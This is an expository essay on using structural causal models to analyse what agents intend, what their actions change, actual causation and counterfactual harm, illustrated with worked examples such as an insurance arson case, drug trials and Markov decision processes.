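# Structural causal models as a tool for reasoning about what agents intend and what their actions change

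## Structural causal models and the sense of intention at issue

A structural causal model describes a situation as a set of variables, with equations that give the value of one variable from the values of its causes. The approach goes back to the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Econometrics, epidemiology, computer science and philosophy have all contributed to it since, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). Researchers usually use these models to predict the effects of intervening in a system, for instance by giving patients a drug. In a smaller, more recent literature, they use the models to study what the agent who intervenes was trying to bring about.

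*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which Bob sets fire to his garage and collects the insurance payment. Alice's car, parked beside the garage, burns too, as Bob knew it would. Bob changed what happened to the garage, the money and the car, but he did it to get the money. Most people would say so without calculating anything, but a model is still useful because its user has to write down the premises behind the verdict, and some of them are more questionable than they look.

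### The garage as a set of equations

Ward and colleagues tell the story without numbers, so the equations and probabilities below are illustrative additions. Each variable is 1 if the statement beside it is true and 0 if false.

| Variable | Statement | Equation or probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | Bob lights the fire | set by factors outside the model |
| W | Faulty wiring starts a fire | 1 with probability 0.1 |
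| P | The insurer does not contest the claim | 1 with probability 0.8 |
| G | The garage burns | G = D or W |
| I | The insurer pays | I = G and P |
| C | Alice's car is destroyed | C = G |

The "or" is inclusive, so the garage burns if Bob lights it, if the wiring fails, or if both happen. W, P and D are independent, so Bob has no inside knowledge of the wiring or of how the insurer will respond.

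Pearl (2011), in *The Causal Foundations of Structural Equation Modeling*, reads each of these equations as an assignment, in which the right-hand side determines the left and never the reverse. C = G and G = C are equivalent in algebra, but as an assignment, G = C would mean that crushing Alice's car burns down Bob's garage, which is false.

W and P are background (or "exogenous") variables, meaning that factors outside the model fix their values. Pearl describes them as factors that the modeller "decides to keep unexplained", so the modeller chooses what the model explains. An electrician would want to know what makes W equal 1, but the probability is enough for a question about Bob. Something must also determine whether Bob lights the fire. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) lets a further background variable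 determine the agent's action. The same approach works here if D copies some factor, such as Bob's state of mind that evening. That factor needs no name as long as the calculations hold D at a known value.

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, an equation for each variable that the model explains, and a probability distribution over the background variables. It leaves out many factors that affect the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas grill, whose flame depends on gas, an igniter and oxygen. The model has no variable for oxygen; the modeller assumes that there is enough for the equations to hold. The garage model likewise assumes that the fire brigade is slow. If the brigade were fast, lighting the fire would no longer guarantee that the garage burns, and the equation G = D or W would be wrong.

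### Graph, settings and solutions

The causal graph of a model has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the equation for the second. Here the arrows run from D and W to G, from G and P to I, and from G to C. The graph contains less information than the equations, since it would look the same if the garage burned only when both Bob lit a match and the wiring failed.

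Missing arrows matter at least as much as drawn ones, because on Pearl's reading each missing arrow is an empirical claim. No arrow runs from C to I, so in the model the car has no effect on how much the insurer pays. No arrow runs directly from D to I either, so Bob's match affects the payment only through the garage fire. This second assumption is hard to believe, since a real insurer would refuse to pay on discovering arson. A modeller who thinks the insurer might find the match has to add an arrow from D to I and change the equation for I.

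The graph is acyclic, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain that one can therefore order the variables so that each depends only on earlier ones, and then solve the equations one at a time. Once D, W and P have values, so does G, and then so do I and C. A setting (some papers say "context") assigns a value to every background variable, and in an acyclic model each setting yields exactly one value for every other variable. With Bob's action fixed, only W and P can vary, which leaves four settings.

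| W | P | Probability | If Bob does not light the fire | If Bob lights the fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.18 | nothing burns, no payment | garage and car burn, no payment |
| 0 | 1 | 0.72 | nothing burns, no payment | garage and car burn, insurer pays |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | garage and car burn, no payment | garage and car burn, no payment |
| 1 | 1 | 0.08 | garage and car burn, insurer pays | garage and car burn, insurer pays |

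The probability column contains all the model's randomness, so nothing within a row is random. In the two rows with faulty wiring, Bob's match makes no difference, since the garage would have burned anyway. Bob did collect his money, so P was 1 that night, but we cannot tell from the facts given so far whether W was 0 or 1, and what would have happened without him depends on W.

### Seeing and doing

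The idea of an intervention makes the equations causal claims rather than summaries of correlations. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation, usually with a fixed value, while leaving all the other equations unchanged. Setting X to x in this way is written do(X = x). For example, suppose a sprinkler system keeps the garage from burning whatever Bob and the wiring do. This is the intervention do(G = 0), which replaces the equation G = D or W with G = 0. The unchanged equations for I and C then give no payment and an intact car. D and W keep their values because the effects of an intervention run only forward along the arrows.

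Observing a value and producing it are therefore different things, and the probabilities can come far apart. Suppose that Bob is away and lights nothing, so D = 0. A neighbour walks past and sees that Alice's car has burned out. How likely is it that Bob's insurer will pay? The car burns only if the garage does, and with Bob away only the wiring can have started that fire. The neighbour can infer that W = 1, and the payment now hangs on P alone:

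Pr(I = 1 | C = 1, D = 0) = Pr(W = 1 and P = 1) / Pr(W = 1) = 0.08 / 0.1 = 0.8.

Now suppose instead that a scrapyard crushes Alice's car by mistake. This is do(C = 1). It removes the equation C = G, and with it any connection between the state of the car and the state of the garage. The insurer will pay only if the wiring happens to fail and the claim goes uncontested:

Pr(I = 1 | do(C = 1), D = 0) = Pr(W = 1 and P = 1) = 0.08.

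The car is a wreck in both cases, but the probability of payment differs by a factor of ten. This is because a car found burned is evidence about what burned it, while a car that someone crushed for unrelated reasons is not evidence about the garage.

For Bob's own action the two probabilities agree, but only because D is independent of W and P. The insurer pays with probability 0.8 whether one sees Bob light the fire or makes him light it. If Bob lit fires only on nights when a friend at the insurance company had promised to approve the claim, payment would follow every fire he was seen to light, while a fire he lit without the promise would still bring payment only 80% of the time. Agents usually act on information like this, so the independence of D is a real restriction. Pearl insists that every conclusion from such a model is conditional on the model's assumptions. He adds that data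 can test only a small part of those assumptions, and the rest requires scientific judgement.

Intervening on Bob's action lets us calculate what he changed, at least on average over the settings. Under do(D = 0), the insurer pays with probability 0.08 and the car burns with probability 0.1. Under do(D = 1), these probabilities are 0.8 and 1. Lighting the fire therefore raised the probability of payment by 0.72 and the probability of losing Alice's car by 0.9. The effect on the car was larger, so the size of an effect evidently doesn't show whether anyone was aiming at it. The graph doesn't show this either, since the payment and the car are each one arrow downstream of the burning garage.

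*Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) gives the example of a smoker. Smoking causes both pleasure and tar deposits in the lungs, and a structural causal model represents the two effects in the same way. The model has no way to represent that the person smokes for the pleasure and would carry on if the tar disappeared. To represent intention, Ward and colleagues add variables for the agent's decision and for what the agent values, while Compagno and Zennaro prefer a new kind of intervention. Both approaches must first specify which notion of intention they aim to capture, because the word covers several.

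### Three things called intention

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opened the modern discussion with *Intention* (1957), which distinguishes expressions of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) still organises the field this way. All three can apply to Bob at once. He may intend to buy a boat in the spring, he lights the fire intentionally rather than by accidentally dropping a cigarette, and he lights it with the intention of collecting the insurance.

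Whether someone acted intentionally depends partly on whether the act was an accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner borrow a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a climber could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. He has done what he was contemplating, but not intentionally. Whether an act is intentional also depends on how one describes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on action, Davidson held that an action is something an agent does that is intentional under some description. Anscombe also points out that a person may know what he is doing under one description and not under another. For example, "lighting a fire", "burning down a garage" and "destroying Alice's car" may all describe a single movement of Bob's hand.

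Philosophers disagree about whether someone in Bob's position destroys the car intentionally. Anscombe imagines a man who pumps water into a house, knows that it is poisoned, and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She does not count this among the answers that mark an action as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches the opposite conclusion about a similar case, holding that someone who keeps pumping for pay after learning of the poison does poison the inhabitants intentionally, though without intending or desiring their harm. A formal definition of acting intentionally would have to choose between these accounts, but both are compatible with the claim that the man did not pump *in order to* poison anyone.

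Intentions to act later raise a different difficulty, because a method that compares what an agent did with what it might have done has little to compare before the agent acts. Davidson at first hoped to explain intention entirely through the reasons for which people act. Each reason combined a favourable attitude towards some kind of action with a belief that the action was of that kind. He later conceded that people can intend to do something before taking any action, like someone who means to write a book review but has not opened the book. Michael Bratman, another American philosopher, has stressed that such intentions involve commitment and not merely a strong desire. Ward and colleagues claim to capture some commitment by applying their definition to an agent's whole rule of conduct instead of a single act. This seems weaker than the commitment Bratman has in mind, because an agent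 can have a rule that covers future actions without being resolved to stick to it.

Causal models mainly address the intention with which someone acts, and Ward and colleagues say explicitly that they mean this sense and neither of the others. It concerns the agent's reasons for choosing the action, which include means as well as ends. In the version of Anscombe's example where the pumper is a willing poisoner, he moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the house's water supply, and fills the supply to poison the inhabitants. Each step gives the intention with which he takes the one before. Similarly, Bob uses the match to burn the garage and burns the garage to get the payment. He intends to burn the garage, although he may not want it burned for its own sake. The fire also destroys the car, but he does not intend that loss, because it leads to nothing he wants.

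Working with only one notion of intention has drawbacks. Anscombe thought it implausible that "intention" simply has three meanings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts explaining their unity as the main task of the philosophy of intention. The causal models do not address this unity. They also leave out part of what lawyers mean by intent. Ward and colleagues distinguish direct intent, which requires that the agent wanted the outcome, from indirect intent, which extends to its almost certain side effects. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it has murdered the passengers with indirect intent, even if their deaths were of no use to him. By that standard, Bob intended to destroy Alice's car. Saying that he lacked direct intent describes his reasons but does not excuse what he did.

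Anscombe's condition on an agent's reasons is that nobody can claim to do one thing in order to achieve another while accepting that the first will not bring about the second. If Bob grants that the fire will not get him the money, he cannot also say that he is lighting it for the money. The causal literature instead supposes that the money will come without the fire. On this test, an outcome was intended if guaranteeing it anyway would have removed the agent's reason to act. If Bob were promised the payment whatever happened to his garage, he would have no reason left to light the fire. He would have as much reason as before if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed in any case.

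## Calculating what would have happened under another action

Under do(D = 0), the insurer pays Bob with probability 0.08. That figure is useful to someone deciding beforehand whether to light the fire. Afterwards, we also know that Bob lit it and the insurer paid. A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had under another action in the actual setting, so the first step in calculating it is to use these facts to work out what that setting was.

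Pearl's method has three steps: abduction, action and prediction (*A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality*, 2023). Abduction updates the probabilities of the background variables given what happened. The action step intervenes to set the agent's action to the alternative. Prediction then solves the altered equations using the updated probabilities.

For the garage, abduction starts from D = 1 and I = 1. The payment shows that P = 1 but leaves W open, so two of the four settings remain. In one the wiring was sound (probability 0.72) and in the other it was faulty (0.08). Dividing each by their total of 0.80 gives 0.90 and 0.10. Now set D to 0 and solve again. With sound wiring nothing burns and Bob gets nothing. With faulty wiring the garage burns anyway, and the insurer pays. Had Bob refrained, then, he would have received the money with probability

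0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10.

The interventional probability is lower because it assumes we don't yet know whether there is a wiring fault (probability 0.1) or whether the claim will be uncontested (0.8), and payment requires both. After the event, we know the claim was uncontested, so only the fault is uncertain. Its probability is still 0.1, because a garage that Bob has set alight burns with or without a fault. If the insurer had refused to pay, we would have inferred P = 0, and the counterfactual probability of payment would have been 0. Averaging the counterfactual probabilities over payment and refusal gives the interventional probability: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08.

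The answer also depends on what else we learn. If an electrician inspects the ruins and finds that the wiring was sound, the probability drops from 0.10 to 0. If she finds a fault, it rises to 1.

### When the action is itself evidence

The two kinds of probability can differ much more when an action carries information about the background, which Bob's action does not. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with an invented drug. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to some disease. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all other patients die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Physicians cannot see resistance, but they prescribe the drug mostly to patients with hypertension, a symptom that only resistant patients have.

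| Group or policy | Probability of survival |
| --- | --- |
| Patients who took the drug | 0.74 |
| Patients who did not | 0.32 |
| Everyone, if all had to take it | 0.25 |
| Everyone, if nobody took it | 0.40 |
| Untreated patients who died, had they taken it | 0.02 |
| Untreated patients who survived, had they taken it | 0.11 |

An official who saw only the top two rows might prescribe the drug to everybody, which would lower overall survival from 44% to 25%. The bottom two rows are counterfactuals. Each is the probability that a patient was resistant, given that the physicians chose not to treat him and given whether he lived or died. Almost none of the untreated patients who died would have survived on the drug, so the physicians were choosing well.

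### Two worlds with one background

Abduction can be awkward because evidence tends to make background variables dependent on each other. Suppose Bob had stayed at home and received nothing. W and P, which were independent before, could then no longer both be 1. Abduction in a large model would require storing a joint distribution over all the background variables. According to *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023), Balke and Pearl developed the twin network in 1994 to avoid this.

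A twin network duplicates every variable that the model explains and keeps one copy of each background variable. In the garage example, Bob's action, the fire, the payment and the car get second copies, D\*, G\*, I\* and C\*. W and P feed both copies. To calculate what would have happened if Bob had refrained, we cut any arrow into D\*, set D\* to 0, enter the facts D = 1 and I = 1 on the actual side, and compute the probability that I\* = 1. As *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) explains, the query then needs only standard probabilistic inference on a larger graph. Observing I = 1 raises the probability that P = 1, and P affects I\*. The result is again 0.10.

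The extra computation is moderate. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and it largely determines how long exact inference takes. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) proves that if the original network has treewidth w, its twin has treewidth at most 2w + 1. Compagno and Zennaro adapt the same construction for their intentional interventions.

*Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) points out that the shared background variables connect the two worlds. Sharing them is a substantive assumption, because it means that the wiring and the insurer would have been the same if Bob had not used his matches. This is easier to accept for the wiring than for the insurer, since a wiring fire might have started on another day and a stricter claims handler might have dealt with it. A modeller who believes this should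 use separate variables for the two claims. Bob's payment would then provide no information about the other claim, and the counterfactual probability would return to 0.08.

### Backtracking

Philosophers distinguish between interventional and backtracking readings of a counterfactual. We replace one equation and keep the background conditions fixed in an interventional reading, whereas in a backtracking reading we keep every equation and ask how the background conditions must have differed for the supposition to be true.

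Intervening and backtracking can give opposite answers. Suppose we ask whether the insurer would still have paid Bob if Alice's car had not burned. Intervening on the car removes the equation C = G and leaves the garage burned, so the insurer certainly pays. If we backtrack, C = G still holds, so an undamaged car means an undamaged garage, and the insurer certainly does not pay. Both questions are sensible. For example, a mechanic who says that the oil would have been low if the warning light had been on is backtracking, and his remark is reasonable even though turning on the light doesn't drain the oil.

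For Bob's own action, the readings agree in the original model, because the different state of mind he would have needed to refrain has no connection with the wiring or the claim. They differ in the earlier variant, where he lights fires only if his friend at the insurance company has promised approval. Under an intervention, Bob refrains but the promise stands, so a wiring fire would have brought him the money, and the probability that he gets it is 0.10. On the backtracking reading, Bob refrains because there was no promise. The insurer would then have approved a claim for a wiring fire with probability 0.8, so the probability that he gets the money is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

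Backtracking also needs a rule for choosing among possible pasts. If the insurer had not paid Bob, it could have been because it contested the claim, in which case Alice would still have lost her car, or because there was no fire, in which case she would have kept it. The equations do not determine which past is closer to what happened.

The earlier test of intention, in which Bob gets his money whatever happens to the garage, requires the interventional reading. In the garage equations, Bob is paid only if there is a fire. On a backtracking reading, guaranteeing the payment would therefore guarantee the fire too, and we could not ask whether Bob would burn his garage if he had the money anyway.

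### What experiments leave open

So far we have taken the equations as given. Usually a researcher has data instead, and even unlimited experiments may not determine a counterfactual.

Let X be 1 if a patient takes a pill and Y be 1 if he recovers, and let U be the toss of a fair coin. In the *inert* model, Y = U, so the pill does nothing. In the *reversing* model, Y = X xor U, so the patient recovers when exactly one of X and U is 1. The pill cures patients who would otherwise have stayed ill and harms those who would otherwise have recovered.

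| U | Inert, no pill | Inert, pill | Reversing, no pill | Reversing, pill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | ill | ill | ill | recovers |
| 1 | recovers | recovers | recovers | ill |

Half the patients recover in every column, so no trial can distinguish the two models, whatever its size. Suppose a patient took the pill and recovered. In the inert model, his coin must have come up 1, so he would have recovered without the pill. In the reversing model, it must have come up 0, so he would have stayed ill without the pill. If the pill reverses the outcome for a fraction q of patients and is inert for the rest, the probability that this patient needed it to recover is q. The trial results are compatible with any q from 0 to 1. Treating the same patient twice would help only if we could assume that his coin lands the same way both times.

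*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) makes this point using essentially the reversing model. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013) had made the more general point that any purely probabilistic causal network corresponds to several sets of equations, which give different counterfactual answers.

Bareinboim and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a hierarchy with three layers. From lowest to highest, they call the layers seeing (observational probabilities), doing (interventional probabilities) and imagining (counterfactual probabilities). A layer collapses in a given model if a lower layer already determines everything in it. They prove that models with any collapse have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have a collapse with probability 0. To show that experiments don't determine counterfactuals,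 they take two settings in which some variable responds differently to an action and swap the two responses with a small probability. The swap can change how often particular responses to different actions occur together without changing any experimental frequency.

Experiments do settle the counterfactuals in some models. If Y simply copies X, for example, no hidden coin can affect how Y responds to X. The link between the garage and Alice's car is like this. A result about randomly drawn models doesn't show that such cases are rare in practice, since engineers build light switches to behave this way.

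Ibeling and Icard prove that we cannot, in general, tell from data whether we are dealing with an exception. Any assumption that would generally let us infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones cannot itself be verified statistically, even if we know the order in time of the variables. The assumption has to come from a source other than the data, such as an understanding of how fires spread. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not rule out causal inference, since much of the field studies what follows from data combined with modest assumptions.

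### Bounds on whether the action was necessary

Even without the equations, data can narrow the range of possible answers. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both did occur. They consider actions and outcomes that either happen or do not. Their simplest bounds also assume that there is no confounding, so that the outcome is as frequent among those who took the action as it would be if everyone took it, and likewise for those who did not. If the outcome has probability p with the action and r without it, then

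max(0, p − r) / p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p, 1 − r) / p.

Suppose the outcome follows 80% of the time with the action and 20% of the time without it. The formula gives a lower bound of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and an upper bound of 0.8/0.8 = 1. Out of 100 people, 80 would get the outcome with the action and 20 would get it without. If those 20 are all among the 80, the action was necessary for the other 60, and 60/80 is 0.75. If those 20 are instead the people who would miss the outcome with the action, the action was necessary for all 80. We cannot tell from the data how the two groups overlap, and Tian and Pearl show that nobody can tighten the bounds without further assumptions.

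Monotonicity is one such assumption. It holds if the action never prevents the outcome. The 20 who would get the outcome without the action are then all among the 80 who would get it with the action, so the probability of necessity is exactly 0.75. Monotonicity also holds in the garage, because lighting the fire never stops a payment. The payment has probability 0.8 with the fire and 0.08 without it, so the bounds alone give 0.9 to 1, and adding monotonicity gives exactly 0.9. This matches the three-step calculation, in which Bob would have received the money anyway with probability 0.10. For the coin-toss pill, the bounds are 0 and 1, so they allow any value, and monotonicity excludes the reversing model by assumption.

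Courts have often held a defendant responsible only if the exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. Without confounding, doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity of at least one half. Tian and Pearl call the courts' rule conservative because the probability may exceed one half even when the exposure less than doubles the risk.

If there is confounding, experiments and ordinary records together can reveal more than either can alone. In the drug example, a trial would show that 25% of the whole population survives if everyone takes the drug, and records show that 21.5% of the population took it and survived. The remaining 3.5% are untreated people who would have survived on the drug. Even if all of them were among the 48.3% of the population who went untreated and died, the drug would have saved only 0.035/0.483, or about 7%, of those who died untreated. The true figure is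 2%, but someone who didn't know the equations could still rule out the charge that the physicians let most of these patients die.

The same data can refute monotonicity but cannot confirm it. Actual survival is 44%, compared with 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did. Actual survival could not exceed 25% if the drug never harmed anyone, or 40% if it never helped anyone. The drug must therefore help some patients and harm others.

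*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens these bounds when the researcher knows part of the causal graph. In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) prove that a single formula gives the best possible bounds for actions and outcomes with any finite number of values.

### Sequences of actions

Many agents act repeatedly, and each action changes the situation in which they choose the next. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action. A counterfactual question might be whether a patient would have recovered if the doctor had changed the dose on the third day. To answer it, one attaches a background variable to each step, infers its likely values from what happened at that step, and runs the process again with different actions. But the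 transition probabilities describe only the effects of interventions, and many sets of equations fit them.

Researchers commonly calculate counterfactuals by assuming the Gumbel-max model. The model adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each possible next state's probability, then selects the state with the highest total. This reproduces the transition probabilities exactly. To calculate what would have happened under another action, researchers keep the random numbers that are consistent with what happened and replace the probabilities with those of the other action.

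Choosing the Gumbel-max model determines counterfactual answers that the data leave open. In the coin-toss pill example, each outcome has probability one half whether or not the pill is taken, so the same random numbers select the same outcome, and Gumbel-max always gives the same answer as the model in which the pill is inert. In the 80 and 20 per cent case, it gives a probability of necessity of exactly 0.75. With only two possible outcomes, using Gumbel-max amounts to assuming monotonicity.

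Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, calculate bounds on counterfactual probabilities instead. Each value of the background variable stands for a table that lists the next state for every combination of state and action. The bounds are the highest and lowest counterfactual probabilities over all ways of weighting these tables that match the transition probabilities. With two states and two actions there are 16 tables, but with ten states and four actions there are 10^40. Closed formulas from earlier work by Lally and others give the bounds without searching over the weightings. The 2026 paper extends these formulas to cases where the transition probabilities are estimated from limited data.

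These bounds depend on assumptions. Without further restrictions, they often run from 0 to 1, and the looseness accumulates over the steps. Lally and colleagues therefore adopt two conditions. Under *counterfactual stability*, the outcome changes only if the alternative action makes some other outcome relatively more likely. Under *counterfactual monotonicity*, observing an outcome never makes it less probable in the counterfactual world, and outcomes that were possible but did not occur never become more probable. Stability alone excludes the reversing model, because the pill doesn't change the odds. The bounds cover every model that meets the conditions, but experiments cannot test whether the conditions hold.

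In simulations, Lally and colleagues used recorded runs to look for the policy that would have had the best guaranteed result. They scored each policy by its average return under the least favourable causal model within their bounds.

| Task | True probabilities known | Bounds learned from data | Gumbel-max learned from data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GridWorld (moving across a board that contains a fire) | 283 | 283 | 227 |
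| Frozen Lake | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.8 |
| Aircraft navigation | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

The results vary a great deal from run to run, especially for the aircraft. The scoring also favours the bounds, since it measures the worst case that they were designed to guard against. The table shows the risk of relying on Gumbel-max when it is wrong, but it is not evidence that it is wrong.

The method also finds the fewest actions the agent would have had to change, which Lally and colleagues compare to identifying an actual cause. In one GridWorld run that ended in the fire, changing a single action would have avoided the fire on most counterfactual paths, but none of them reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% reached it. Gumbel-max often underestimated how many changes were necessary.

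Language models also make it unclear what counts as the same action. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and recent methods treat each choice of token as a Gumbel-max step. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this always raises the counterfactual probability of the token the model actually chose. In the paper's example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the agent had met a lion in the jungle instead, the token-level calculation would favour option 2 again, even though option 2 there is to face the lion.

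They address this by adding a variable for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is cautious or brave. They infer the background noise from the meaning of the observed action, work out the counterfactual meaning, and then find actions in the new situation that fit it. The agent that hid from the bear becomes more likely to avoid the lion. In tests on a text-based game, short biographies and Reddit comments, this kept the meaning of the model's output more consistent than the token-level method. Consistency is a reasonable goal, but the results can't be checked against what the agent would really have done, because no record of that exists. Someone also has to choose which meanings matter, and an analyst who sorted the options by speed instead of courage could get a different answer.

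One can also doubt that anything should carry over from the bear to the lion. Bob's payment revealed a fact about his insurer, whereas the noise behind a language model's choice is only a random number that the software used to pick a token. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that, for questions that condition only on the prompt, the counterfactual probabilities of a language model's outputs are the same as the observational ones. On that account, one can learn what the agent would have done about the lion by giving it the lion prompt and recording how often it chooses each option.

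## When an action counts as a cause, a harm or a ground for blame

If the wiring in Bob's garage was faulty, the garage would have burned without him and Alice would have lost her car anyway. Bob could use the but-for test to argue that he did not cause the loss. Under this test, an act causes an injury only if the injury would not have occurred without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the idea to David Hume and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. However, the test fails in some very simple cases.

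Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy is waiting with another rock and would have thrown it if she had not thrown hers. The bottle would still have shattered without Suzy's throw, so by the but-for test she did not cause it to shatter. Billy didn't either, since he never threw anything.

### Holding the bystanders still

Halpern and Pearl published a definition that handles this case in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In the simplified version, an event (or a combination of events) is an actual cause of an outcome in a given setting if it meets three conditions:

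1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at the values they actually took and change the event, the outcome does not happen.
3. No smaller part of the event meets conditions 1 and 2.

If the set in condition 2 is empty, the condition is just the but-for test, so anything that passes that test still counts as a cause. Condition 3 keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

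Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply the definition to Suzy and Billy. S is 1 if Suzy throws, B is 1 if Billy throws and H is 1 if the bottle shatters. The equations are B = 1 − S and H = S or B. Suzy actually throws, so S = 1, B = 0 and H = 1, which satisfies condition 1. Condition 2 holds because setting S to 0 while holding B at its actual value of 0 gives H = 0, meaning the bottle survives. Condition 3 holds because a single event has no smaller parts. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause. Holding B at 0 overrides Billy's equation, as any intervention would, and this is legitimate because Billy did not actually throw.

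In a variant, both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first. A model that contains only the two throws and the bottle can't distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's. Halpern and Pearl add variables for whether each rock hits the bottle while it is intact. Billy's rock doesn't. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw never saves the bottle, whatever we hold fixed, because Suzy's rock still hits it. Halpern concludes that claiming one potential cause pre-empted another requires a variable whose value shows which of them produced the outcome. In a shooting, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered the body.

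The garage model has no such variable. It also treats the wiring as a background variable, and this definition allows only variables with equations to be causes. Suppose we give the wiring variable, W, an equation by having it copy a hidden defect. If the wiring is faulty and Bob lights the fire, changing D alone never saves the garage, but changing D and W together does. The match and the fault are therefore jointly the cause, and each is only part of a cause. Halpern thinks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. If an investigator found that Bob's fire had destroyed the wiring before it could spark, we could add a variable for whether the wiring ignited the garage. Holding that variable at 0 would make Bob's match a cause by itself.

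The definition still gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there and he wants the bodyguard to look good. If we keep the poison and remove the antidote, the man dies. The antidote therefore counts as a cause of his survival, although without it nobody would have poisoned him. Halpern's remedy is to rank situations by how normal they are and ignore comparisons with any that are not at least as normal as what happened. This excludes the comparison in which the assassin adds poison without the antidote, because it contradicts the story. Halpern admits that a modeller could use such a ranking to deny any causal claim. He also says he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is the right one.

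### Harm compared with what?

To say that an action harmed someone, we also need to know how well off she would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this comparison into a formula:

harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual)).

U(actual) is how good the outcome was for the affected person, and U(default) is how good it would have been for her if the agent had taken some default action. We average over the settings that remain possible once we know what happened. To find the expected harm of an action in advance, we also average over its possible outcomes. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps gains in some settings from cancelling losses in others. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit.

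They illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the rest. If recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, with no treatment as the default, the expected values are as follows.

| Treatment | Probability of recovery | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
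| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Half of the patients would have recovered untreated, and treatment 2 kills a fifth of them, which gives the harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility, which is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

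Whether an action counts as a harm depends heavily on the default. Suppose a woman doesn't give her neighbour golf clubs that he would have enjoyed. She has harmed him if the default is to give him the clubs, but has only failed to benefit him if the default is to keep them. Keeping them seems the right default for a neighbour, whereas a shop clerk whose customer has already paid is expected to hand them over. The right default depends on what one person owes another, which the formula cannot determine. Richens and colleagues leave that judgement to whoever applies the formula.

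*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) offers a rival account. As Richens and colleagues restate it, an action harms someone if she ends up below a default level of utility and the action is an actual cause of her getting that outcome rather than a better one. "Rather than" comes from a version of the three conditions in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), which compares both the action and the outcome with specific alternatives. The rival account replaces the default action with a default level of utility, which someone must also choose.

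The simple formula fails when a second threat would have caused the same loss. Suppose a thief steals a man's golf clubs, and another thief would have taken them a moment later. Under the simple formula, the theft did no harm, because the man would have lost his clubs anyway. Under the rival account, it did harm him if the default level is having the clubs. He has fallen below that level, and he would have kept the clubs if the first thief had left them alone and the other thief had still done nothing. Richens and colleagues get the same answer with a path-specific version of their formula, which gives a harm of 1 instead of 0 because it ignores any effect of the theft that runs through the other thief's behaviour.

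But ignoring such effects is sometimes wrong, as Richens and colleagues show with two stories that have the same equations. In one, a thief takes one of a man's two dollars, which stops a more skilful thief from taking both. In the other, a woman shoots a captive, killing him painlessly before his captor can torture him to death. They want to say that the thief harmed her victim and the shooter did not. They therefore use the path-specific measure for the theft and the total measure for the shooting, because the woman intended to prevent the torture. The choice of measure can thus depend on already knowing what the agent intended, so we can't safely use harm to infer intentions.

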